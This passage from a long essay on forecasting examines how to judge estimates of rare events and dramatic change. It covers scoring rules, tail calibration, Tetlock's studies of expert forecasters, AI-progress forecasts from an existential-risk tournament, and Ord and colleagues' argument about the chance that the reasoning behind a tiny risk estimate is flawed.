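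The claim that nobody could detect overestimation is therefore too strong, but two parts of the argument still hold. First, the questions in such a test would be unlike an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the problem to a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who predicts that aliens will land within a year. The record wouldn't make the prediction credible, because nobody knows whether skill at one kind of question carries over to the other. A thousand questions about coups and bank failures could show that a person doesn't generally overestimate small probabilities, but applying that result to a new technology would take a further argument.

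A record of 1,000 questions can show that a 1% estimate is too high, but it cannot show whether the right figure is one in 100,000 or one in a million. Tournaments also rarely ask suitable questions. The Good Judgment Project's sponsor avoided events with chances below 10%, so the project's data contain few of the cases needed to tell F from G.

### What the scoring rules reward

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the log score encourages people to inflate small risks. A forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, so they say an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of the plausible range. They specify in a footnote that the best forecast is the mean of the range, which may be well above the median.

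The footnote is right. An event either happens or doesn't, so the expected score of any forecast depends only on the mean of the probabilities the forecaster considers possible. Suppose someone thinks the chance of an accident is equally likely to be 0.0001%, 0.01% or 1%. The mean is 0.34%, which is 34 times the median but only a third of the highest value. It is the best forecast under both the log score and the Brier score. It is high because the 1% possibility contributes nearly all of it, not because the log score gives an infinite penalty when an event forecast at zero happens.

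Reporting the mean doesn't inflate the risk either, because about 0.34% of events would happen over many cases where the forecaster was unsure in this way. Any higher or lower report increases the expected log loss. In this example, reporting 1%, about three times the mean, adds 0.0030, and reporting a third of the mean adds 0.0015. Reporting the median of 0.01%, which is much further from the mean, adds 0.0086. The log score therefore rewards forecasters for taking unlikely but serious possibilities into account without exaggerating them.

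Errors in recording outcomes do give forecasters a reason to exaggerate small probabilities. Paleka and colleagues consider a contest in which the organizers wrongly resolve a random fraction η of the questions. If the true probabilities are spread evenly, a forecaster who knows all of them will get a better log score by never going below 2η/(1 + 2η) or above the matching limit near 100%. If 0.5% of outcomes are wrong, the best lower limit is about 1%. Automated systems that resolve questions from news searches get 1% to 5% of them wrong, which gives lower limits of about 2% to 9%. A forecaster like G may thus score better than F because of the organizers' mistakes.

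Such mistakes also make small probabilities harder to check. If the organizers record 0.5% of outcomes wrongly, events with a 0.1% chance appear to happen 0.6% of the time, and events with a 1% chance 1.5% of the time. The ratio between the two rates falls from 10 to about 2.5, and the number of questions needed to tell the two groups apart rises from about 630 to about 1,400.

Prizes can push forecasters in the opposite direction. A contest that rewards only the winner encourages bold answers, because finishing last is no worse than finishing second. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who chose answers to maximize the chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each one. Suppose a contest includes 20 independent events with a 1% chance each. There is an 82% chance that none of them will happen, in which case an entrant who says 0.1% for each will outscore a rival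 who honestly says 1%. The winners of short contests may therefore be people who underestimate rare events.

This problem is worse when questions share a common cause. Many political questions, for example, depend on who wins an election. An entrant who treats one result as certain has a good chance of an outstanding score, while an honest entrant who allows for both results scores near the middle. Testing forecasters over several separate periods makes the first strategy less likely to succeed.

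### Judging only the disasters

People usually look back at forecasts after something has gone wrong and ask who saw it coming. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this favors forecasters who always predict disaster.

Suppose 1,000 towns each have a 1% chance of a flood this year, and ten of them flood. A careful forecaster said 1% for every town, and an alarmist said 50%. On the ten flooded towns, the alarmist looks far better, with a Brier score of 0.25 against the careful forecaster's 0.98. Over all 1,000 towns, the careful forecaster's average score is 0.0099 and the alarmist's is still 0.25. Scoring only the 990 dry towns would instead favor forecasts that are too low, since a forecaster who said 0% everywhere would have a perfect score.

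Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. The perfect forecaster used the predictable part correctly. Another forecaster ignored it and always gave the overall distribution. An "extremist" used the predictable part but added a large constant to every forecast. In the table, lower scores are better.

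| Forecaster | Log loss, all outcomes | Log loss, highest 5% of outcomes only | Score weighted toward extremes, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Overall distribution | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

The extremist has by far the worst score over all outcomes but the best over the highest 5%. The last column uses a scoring rule that emphasizes extreme outcomes without discarding the others. When the outcome isn't extreme, the rule penalizes forecasters according to how much probability they gave to an extreme one. This ranks the forecasters correctly. The reversal also disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because a good forecaster can then anticipate most extremes. It is therefore a danger mainly in fields where even the best forecasts are uncertain.

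The dilemma can have serious consequences for forecasters. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect to be judged only after disasters have a reason to exaggerate, because nobody checks their false alarms and correctly predicting a disaster makes them famous.

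An evaluator can still focus on rare events fairly if they select cases by forecast instead of by outcome. They can collect every event that someone gave less than 1%, or every question on which two forecasters' probabilities differed tenfold, and count how many of the events happened. The calculation for F and G relies on this kind of selection.

Scoring rules that emphasize extremes don't reduce the number of cases needed. Lerch and colleagues simulated tests between a correct forecast and one with the wrong shape, and in most settings the plain log score detected the difference at least as well as the weighted scores. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics, explains why. When one of two forecasts is exactly right, no test with a given error rate is better at identifying it than a test that compares the probabilities the two forecasts gave to everything that happened. Comparing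 their log scores does nearly the same thing.

### Checking calibration in the tail

Many forecasts concern an amount, such as tomorrow's rainfall, rather than a yes-or-no event. The forecaster gives a probability for every possible amount, and researchers usually check whether, for example, 80% of outcomes fall within the ranges that should contain 80% of them. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that forecasts can pass such checks and still be unreliable for extremes. Most outcomes aren't extreme, so the checks can miss errors about the heaviest storms.

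They propose two checks for outcomes above a high threshold. The occurrence check compares how often outcomes exceed the threshold with how often the forecasts implied they would. Suppose a weather service's forecasts imply 20 days with more than 100 millimeters of rain and 40 such days occur. The ratio is 2, so the service's probabilities for extreme rain were on average half as high as they should have been. The severity check uses only the days that exceeded the threshold and compares the size of the excess with the forecast. A forecaster can pass one check and fail the other, for example by predicting the right number of floods but underestimating how high the water rises.

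The occurrence check is limited by the same shortage of events. If the forecasts imply 2 days of extreme rain and 4 occur, the ratio is also 2, but even if the forecasts were right, 4 or more such days would occur by chance about 14% of the time. Raising the threshold makes the check more relevant to disasters but leaves fewer cases to count. Allen and colleagues define tail calibration by what happens as the threshold approaches the most extreme possible outcome, so any check on real data has to use thresholds well below that limit.

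Scoring rules cannot replace these checks. A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the best expected score, but Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no such rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from forecasts with the wrong tail. They extend the result to several rules used together. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) says that training a statistical model on a score that emphasizes extremes doesn't guarantee tail calibration either, and suggests adding a direct penalty for miscalibrated extremes.

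The choice of score can reverse a ranking. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested language models on simulated worlds with both yes-or-no questions and questions about amounts. More capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions, with a correlation of 0.45 between capability and accuracy, but worse on the matching questions about amounts far in the future (−0.42). The score for amounts in effect adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold, including very high ones. When the researchers turned forecasts of amounts into yes-or-no forecasts at a single threshold, the more capable models did better again, because their errors were in the upper tail and did not show up at that threshold.

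## Do forecasters expect too much or too little dramatic change?

The worst disasters are too rare for the checks described in the last section, but researchers have long records of forecasts about smaller upheavals, such as changes of government, new borders, new nuclear powers and sudden technical progress. Forecasters have made errors in both directions. Political experts have usually expected more change than occurred, yet events they had dismissed also happened surprisingly often. In 2022, skilled forecasters expected too much progress in climate technology and far too little in AI.

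### Experts who expected too much change

The best-known record comes from Philip Tetlock, who spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 economists, political scientists, journalists and other professionals, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Jason Collins's notes on the book, participants usually rated three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10. One outcome usually meant more of the same, and the other two meant change in one direction or the other. For example, a question might ask whether a government would lose ground, keep its position or strengthen it at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between.

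The average expert barely beat someone who gives every outcome a one-in-three chance. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, add that simple rules that always predicted more of the same did slightly better than the average expert, and that formal statistical models beat everyone.

According to a review by Steve LeCompte, the forecasters in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* overestimated the probability of change. Specialists did this more than professionals forecasting outside their own field. Tetlock's explanation is that people judge how likely a dramatic event is by how good a story they can tell about it. A convincing account of how a government might suddenly fall influences them more than the fact that governments seldom fall, and specialists presumably know more such accounts.

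Working through scenarios made this worse. Experts who did so raised their probabilities for the outcomes they had imagined, especially outcomes that involved change. Their probabilities for alternative outcomes could add up to far more than 100%, much as naming the parts of an event raises its judged probability. The effect was strongest among those Tetlock calls foxes, who drew on many ideas and were usually the better forecasters. Hedgehogs, who explained everything with one big idea, tended to go back to their earlier forecasts. In ordinary forecasting, however, hedgehogs overpredicted change more than foxes did.

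Forecasters could also make these errors without a taste for drama, if their answers drift toward giving every option the same probability. On a question with three options, one of which is the status quo, equal probabilities put two thirds on change. A forecaster who drifts toward them will therefore overestimate change whenever the status quo holds more than a third of the time.

The choice of questions also affected the result. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock*, the economist Bryan Caplan points out that Tetlock chose difficult and controversial subjects and left out questions that experts would have found "dumb". Caplan concludes that experts are overconfident about controversies, but they need not be overconfident about matters on which their field agrees. Easier questions would have raised the experts' scores. But where the experts agreed that nothing would happen, a rule that always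 predicts no change would have gained at least as much, so adding such questions would not have helped the experts beat it.

### Events that experts dismissed

A New York Times review of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) gives two figures from the 2005 study that seem to support the opposite conclusion. About 15% of the events that experts said had little or no chance did happen, and about 27% of the events they called sure things did not. If the first group consisted of answers of 0 on the 0-to-10 scale, rounding cannot explain the 15%, because experts should have rounded down to 0 only if they believed the chance was below 5%.

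These figures are strong evidence of overconfidence, but they don't show that the experts expected too little change. An expert who is sure that a regime will fall gives its survival little or no chance. If the regime survives, the forecast counts among the 15%, even though the expert expected too much change. The hedgehogs gave forecasts of 0% and 100% more often than the foxes, so the same people could easily have expected too much change in some cases and too little in others.

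The same caution applies to the surprise index, which measures how often the truth falls outside a range that a person was almost sure would contain it. Participants give a low and a high figure for an unknown quantity, judging that there is a 1% chance the truth is below the range and a 1% chance it is above. The truth should therefore fall outside the range only 2% of the time. When Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa tried this at Harvard around 1969, at least a third of the true values fell outside. After participants had seen their results and tried again, about a fifth still did.

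People who give such narrow ranges will underestimate the chance of extreme values, which is the mistake that matters when planning a flood wall. But an outcome can also fall outside the range because nothing changed. If an economist predicts that a currency will lose between 20% and 40% of its value and it stays level, the result counts as a surprise.

Particular events give clearer examples of forecasters expecting too little change. In 1988, Tetlock asked experts about the future of the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991. When he asked them in 1992 and 1993 what probabilities they had given, they remembered higher figures than they had written down, according to Porchlight Books' review of *Superforecasting*. One who had said 20% recalled saying 70%. People who judge forecasters from memory will therefore tend to miss such underestimates.

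Gardner and Tetlock describe a similar failure. The Economist's special issue previewing 2011 mentioned none of the three biggest events of that year's first half: the uprisings in the Arab world, the Japanese earthquake and tsunami, and the killing of Osama bin Laden. Gardner and Tetlock knew of no other forecaster who had predicted any of them.

This failure is compatible with the finding that experts expect too much change. Suppose 100 independent shocks each have a 2% chance of happening in a given year. A forecaster who predicts a particular one will probably be wrong, yet there is an 87% chance that at least one happens, and two happen on average. A person can therefore overestimate the probability of every shock on a list and still be unprepared for a year with a shock in it, particularly if the list is incomplete.

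### Nuclear weapons and borders

Most of the forecasts in *Expert Political Judgment* covered no more than five years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored a small side experiment from the same project, with forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list, and also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes.

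India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. India was on only one of the lists and the other two countries were on both, so 5 of the 42 nuclear questions ended in change. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in change, including the secession of part of Sudan and the border changes between Russia and Ukraine. The averages in the second row of the table are calculated from the paper's figures.

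| Within 25 years | Nuclear powers | Borders and secessions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that changed | 12% | 23% |
| Average forecast | about 17% | about 20% |
| Brier score of always predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Brier score of the forecasters | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Average forecast for cases that changed, specialists | 72% | 37% |
| Average forecast for cases that changed, others | 52% | 41% |

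The forecasters expected too many new nuclear powers and too few new borders. Their average forecasts for the two subjects differed by only about three points, while the actual rates differed by eleven, which is the pattern compression would produce.

The answer scale makes the two errors harder to compare. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and the researchers told them to answer 0 for any probability below 5%. As a result, 65% of all answers were 0. If these zeros represented an average belief of 2%, the forecasters' real average was about 1.3 points higher than the recorded one. That would shrink the underestimate of border changes by more than a third and increase the overestimate of nuclear proliferation.

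Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than non-specialists mainly because they could tell dangerous cases from harmless ones. When non-specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 45% of the time, compared with 23% for specialists. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon nine years later. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, perhaps because building a bomb follows well-known engineering principles and secession doesn't.

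The forecasters also failed to raise their estimates enough for longer periods. An event with a steady 10% chance every five years has a 41% chance over 25 years. Most forecasters whose first estimate was 10% or more gave lower long-range figures than this kind of calculation implies. This mistake can make a forecaster expect too little change over a generation, or it can offset a first estimate that was too high.

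These forecasters easily beat the no-change rule, unlike the experts in the main study. A rule that always gives 0% has a Brier score equal to the share of cases that change, so it is much easier to beat when 23% of cases change than when 1% do. The researchers chose subjects where they expected change in 5% to 25% of cases, to give forecasters a fair chance. Because the study had so few participants, and three countries accounted for every nuclear test, it is better evidence that forecasters can err in both directions than of how large their errors usually are.

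### Forecasts from 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a more recent test, and 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by the middle of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the largest errors concerned AI. The questions covered three standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to the actual outcomes.

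| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups instead overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The median forecast was 32 times as high among superforecasters and 60 times among experts.

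Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. The domain experts did clearly better on the AI questions, so the superforecasters presumably made up the difference on other subjects. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been around the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

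Even so, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median forecasts may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but there is no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

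Some of the tournament's AI forecasts cannot be checked until 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for work on the dangers of advanced AI, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

The participants also forecast how fast spending on AI training would grow. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with those of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Superforecasters expected growth of 6% to 11% a year and the experts 6% to 20%, while Epoch estimated 34% to 91%. Over five years, the superforecasters' figures would multiply spending by 1.4 to 1.7, and Epoch's by 4 to 26.

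### Who picks the questions

How much change a forecaster should expect depends heavily on which cases the question writers include. Tetlock and colleagues included only countries that might plausibly want a nuclear weapon. If they had asked about all 200 or so countries in both years, the share of cases that changed within 25 years would have fallen from 12% to about 1%. Forecasters who gave each additional country even a 2% chance would have overestimated the risk from those countries, but nobody could have noticed because forecasters answered in steps of 10%.

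Question writers prefer events that people worry about. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* counts 2,821 risk-monitoring markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, with questions such as whether Pakistan will strike India by Friday or whether an American bank will fail by the end of January. Of these, 199 are about conflicts and have daily or weekly deadlines.

Short deadlines produce many questions that resolve "no". Suppose a platform asks every week for a year whether one country will attack another by Friday, and a single attack comes in week 30. Then 51 of the 52 questions, or 98%, resolve "no". Someone who always answers 0% fails to foresee the attack but has an average Brier score of 0.019. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* (2026) measured a worse score, 0.025, for Polymarket's prices a day before closing, but warns that this score can't be compared with scores from tournaments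 with harder questions.

A high share of "no" answers is therefore weak evidence that the public expects too much change. If traders put the weekly chance of an attack at 2% and one attack happens that year, they were about right, even though 51 of the 52 weekly questions resolved "no". The share of "no" answers can show an error only when it is compared with the probabilities people gave.

Written questions also leave out events that nobody thought to ask about. Judging forecasters on these questions will tend to make them look as if they expect too much change, because the writers chose the most alarming possibilities of the day. Forecasters will look as if they expect too little change when judged on the year's biggest news, because that news is often something people had not thought of. Neither method gives a fair sample of everything that might have happened.

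### Trends and breaks

The tournament's forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Both groups may have made the same mistake in each case by expecting a departure from recent trends. Language models had been improving very fast. The best score on MATH rose from about 7% in early 2021 to about 50% in June 2022, as the tournament began, so predicting slow growth meant predicting a dramatic change. Carbon capture from the air was tiny and barely growing. Someone who simply continued each trend would have expected rapid progress in AI and very little in carbon capture.

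People who assume that tomorrow will look like today make large errors when something is growing exponentially. Zucker's example in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* is the early response to COVID-19, when some people saw no reason to panic because the United States had only ten known cases. If cases double every three days, ten become about 10,000 within a month. Zucker argues that when there is no historical precedent, experts too often assume that nothing will happen until they have proof that it is happening.

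Steep trends also end, often for reasons a careful observer can identify. Collins's *Why prediction is pointless* quotes a passage from Tetlock's book about the sharp rise in oil prices in the late 1970s. Some observers expected high prices to encourage conservation, exploration and other sources of energy, which would push prices back down. In the early 1980s, they correctly predicted that OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, had already had its greatest successes. On this view, large shifts provoke reactions that limit them, so forecasts of prolonged radical change are generally unlikely to come true. Whether a trend will last depends on whether such a reaction is likely, which forecasters cannot tell from the trend alone.

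Many dramatic firsts are points on a trend. No AI had won a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad before 2025, so a forecaster who relied on precedent would have started from a base rate of zero. But AI's mathematical ability had been rising for years, and a gold medal was a threshold it would eventually cross if the rise continued. North Korea's first nuclear test also followed years of visible preparation. For events like these, a forecaster should estimate how far away the threshold is and how fast the trend is approaching it, instead of counting how often they have happened.

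Other dramatic changes come without visible warning. American intelligence analysts knew in 2010 that Tunisia and Egypt were vulnerable to unrest, but that had been true for decades. A Tunisian fruit seller's suicidal protest set off the uprisings, and their course depended on millions of people guessing what others would do. A forecaster can put a rough yearly probability on such an event, but cannot say which year it will happen.

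Forecasters who give a dramatic change too low a probability can still score best if it doesn't happen. In 1997, the specialists in Tetlock's study put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No such attack took place, so the specialists had better (lower) Brier scores, averaging 0.01 against 0.06 over the 10-year and 25-year forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. They add that nobody can tell from one run of history whether the yearly risk was 5% or a billion times smaller.

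### How much a surprise proves

A single surprise as large as the olympiad result is weak evidence that superforecasters are bad at judging unlikely events. If a well-calibrated forecaster makes 30 independent forecasts of 2.3%, there is a 50% chance that at least one of the events will happen, and a critic who looks through the list afterwards will pick out that one.

The result would be stronger evidence if the critic had named the question in advance. Suppose the critic had put the chance of a gold medal at 20%, about nine times the superforecasters' estimate. The gold medal would then shift the odds between the two views by a factor of about nine in the critic's favor, which is substantial but not decisive.

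A single outcome also can't show whether a forecaster was insightful or just cautious. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock recalls that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 presidential election, while the most overconfident gave 95% or 98%. Her defeat counts in favor of the first group, which gave it 6 to 15 times the probability that the second group did. But it would count even more in favor of someone who knew nothing about politics and said 50%.

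Several surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, provided they are independent. If the four AI questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results, and the domain experts' probabilities would imply about 1 in 500. The results would then favor the experts' view by a factor of about 65.

The four questions were almost certainly linked, because faster progress in language models raises scores on all of these tests. At the extreme, the other three results would have been certain if AI won the gold medal. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the gold medal alone, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the factor would fall from 65 to less than 4. The true factor lies between these two extremes. The more closely the questions were linked, the more the four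 results reflect a single error about the speed of AI progress. Such an error is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' other forecasts of AI progress, but it is only slight evidence about how well they judge the chance of a coup.

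## How small can an estimate be when the reasoning behind it may be wrong?

A single wrong assumption, such as the superforecasters' belief that AI would improve slowly, can make every forecast that depends on it too low. Such a mistake matters more for smaller forecasts. A forecast of one in a billion leaves almost no room for error, unlike a forecast of 20%, and few chains of reasoning are reliable enough to justify it.

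### The argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this concern into a formula. When a report calculates the chance of a catastrophe, its figure holds only if its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the report's figure times the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument fails, times the chance that it fails.

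Suppose a model gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is flawed, in which case the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening. The possible flaw alone adds 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, to the overall probability. This is 10,000 times the model's figure, so the total is also about one in 100,000, and it would hardly change if the model's figure were one in a trillion.

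The same flaw barely affects larger probabilities. If the model had given 5%, the total would be 4.996%. Ord and colleagues argue that nearly any correction to an estimate very close to zero raises it, because such an estimate has almost no room to be too high.

Personal judgments are wrong more often than published calculations, so the formula makes a difference to them at higher probabilities. If a forecaster gives a coup a 0.1% chance, but the reasoning has a 5% chance of being wrong, in which case the coup would have a 10% chance, the overall chance of a coup is about 0.6%. The failure rate may be higher than 5%, since, as measured by the surprise index, ranges that people were 98% sure contained the truth missed it at least a third of the time.

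### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model based on the theory, and calculations, any of which can fail. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces extra heat. In 1954, the designers of the American nuclear test Castle Bravo expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft through a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

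Insurers have made similar mistakes. In a talk reported in Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Ord said that insurance models for New Orleans at Lloyd's of London had left out the risk that the city's levees would fail.

The paper also collects evidence on error rates.

| What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Retracted biomedical papers | about 0.006% |
| Estimated retractions if every journal received the scrutiny of the top ones | 0.1% to 1% |
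| Wrong drug doses in hospitals | about 1% to 2% |
| Flawed statistical results in samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% |
| Spreadsheets with errors, according to audits | about 88% |

None of these rates measures how often a risk estimate is badly wrong. Most of the errors in the two journals came from rounding or transcription, which seldom change a conclusion, and a mistake in a spreadsheet may not affect its result. Retractions miss every serious error that nobody notices. Ord and colleagues consider a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 optimistic. It is a reasonable rough figure for a published calculation, but the evidence is not precise enough to distinguish it from 1 in 100. A rate of 1 in 100 would make the total in the worked example ten times higher.

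### Particle colliders

Their main example is the safety of particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York could create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert the Earth into more strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and that the Moon and stars have survived them. A 1999 analysis used this argument to put the chance of a dangerous strangelet below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

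The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

The safety case did have a flaw that experts had overlooked. In 2005, when the collider had already run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. That was lower than the original limit, so the experts' conclusion still held.

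Ord and colleagues then asked how safe the larger collider at CERN would have to be. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of the collider destroying the Earth and its 6.5 billion people would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously wrong, the chance of disaster if it was wrong would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume the chance was that low without a further argument.

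*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists never published a probability that the collider would create a black hole that destroys the Earth. But Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main safety analysis, said at a conference that the chance was below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure could be right if the physics is correct, but the full probability must also include the risk if the physics is wrong. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of error, with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if there is an error, would contribute 10⁻¹⁸.

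### The risk if the argument fails

The result depends heavily on the risk if the argument fails, which is the hardest number to estimate. The table keeps the model's estimate at one in a billion and the chance that the model is flawed at 1 in 1,000.

| Risk if the model is flawed | Total risk | Multiple of the model's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
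| 0.1% | about 1 in a million | about 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million | 2 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that when an argument fails, people should return to what they would have believed without it. Suppose an election model gives the incumbent a one-in-a-billion chance of losing. Without the model, someone who knew nothing else would say 50%. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being worthless, the incumbent has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing.

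If Bob is one of a billion players in a lottery, his chance of winning is one in a billion. The lottery might be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so that possibility doesn't raise his chance.

By the same reasoning, an argument that someone is 99% confident in can reduce a probability at most a hundredfold. A person who gave a collider disaster a 1% chance before reading the safety report should not go below 0.01% afterwards, while someone who started at one in a million can go as low as one in 100 million. The critics' scenario required the collider to produce black holes that lasted, lost their electric charge and grew quickly, none of which had been proven. A starting figure well below 0.15% is therefore defensible, although Ord and colleagues are right that it has to be justified.

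If the chance that an argument against a claim is wrong always justified giving the claim a sizable probability, people could use it to support any absurd claim. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes a related objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities matter, a sufficiently terrible imagined disaster could rule out almost any action. Ord and colleagues reply that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

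That reply concerns how to act, but there is also a limit on the probabilities a person can consistently assign. Suppose 10,000 prophets each name a different minute next week when the world will end. Anyone who gave each prophecy a 0.1% chance, on the grounds that their own skepticism might be mistaken, would give them a total probability of 1,000%, even though at most one can be true. The prophecies have to share the small chance that the skeptic is wrong.

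Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be flawed. Suppose it would raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, but has a 90% chance of being wrong. The average of the two figures, weighted by their chances of being right, is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original estimate.

### When a very small number is justified

Some estimates of tiny probabilities are reliable. Ord and colleagues note that running a lottery requires correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million. Organizers can do this because they know how many tickets they sell and control the draw.

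A long record can also justify a small number if the next case resembles the past ones. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, so the rule of three puts the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes below about one in 100,000. This bound is still open to doubt for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, explain that a species' own history can never include its extinction. The record also provides no evidence about new dangers.

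Physical models can support smaller probability estimates than records alone. Ord and colleagues cite an expert estimate of about one in a billion a year for large asteroid impacts. Astronomers understand the orbits well and can count asteroids through telescopes. The same model predicts how often smaller asteroids should strike, and scientists can check those predictions against craters.

Models of human behavior are much less reliable, and their results can look precise while depending almost entirely on the inputs. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape control, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

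Adding an independent argument also reduces the chance that the reasoning fails. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the risk is 1% when both fail, the total in the worked example drops from one in 100,000 to about one in 90 million. But if the arguments also share an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the total is about one in a million, so the second argument reduces the risk tenfold instead of a thousandfold.

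The safety analysis for CERN used this approach. Its arguments were that black holes would evaporate almost at once, that any that did not would keep their charge, and that any that lasted and lost their charge would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

### Taleb and Tetlock on extreme losses

An accurate probability can still mislead people about a disaster whose size varies. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, has raised this objection to forecasting tournaments. His paper *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) distinguishes the chance that a loss passes some threshold from the expected loss beyond it. The two are nearly interchangeable when extreme losses are only slightly larger than the threshold, but they differ greatly when losses have a fat tail, meaning that a few huge losses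 account for much of the total.

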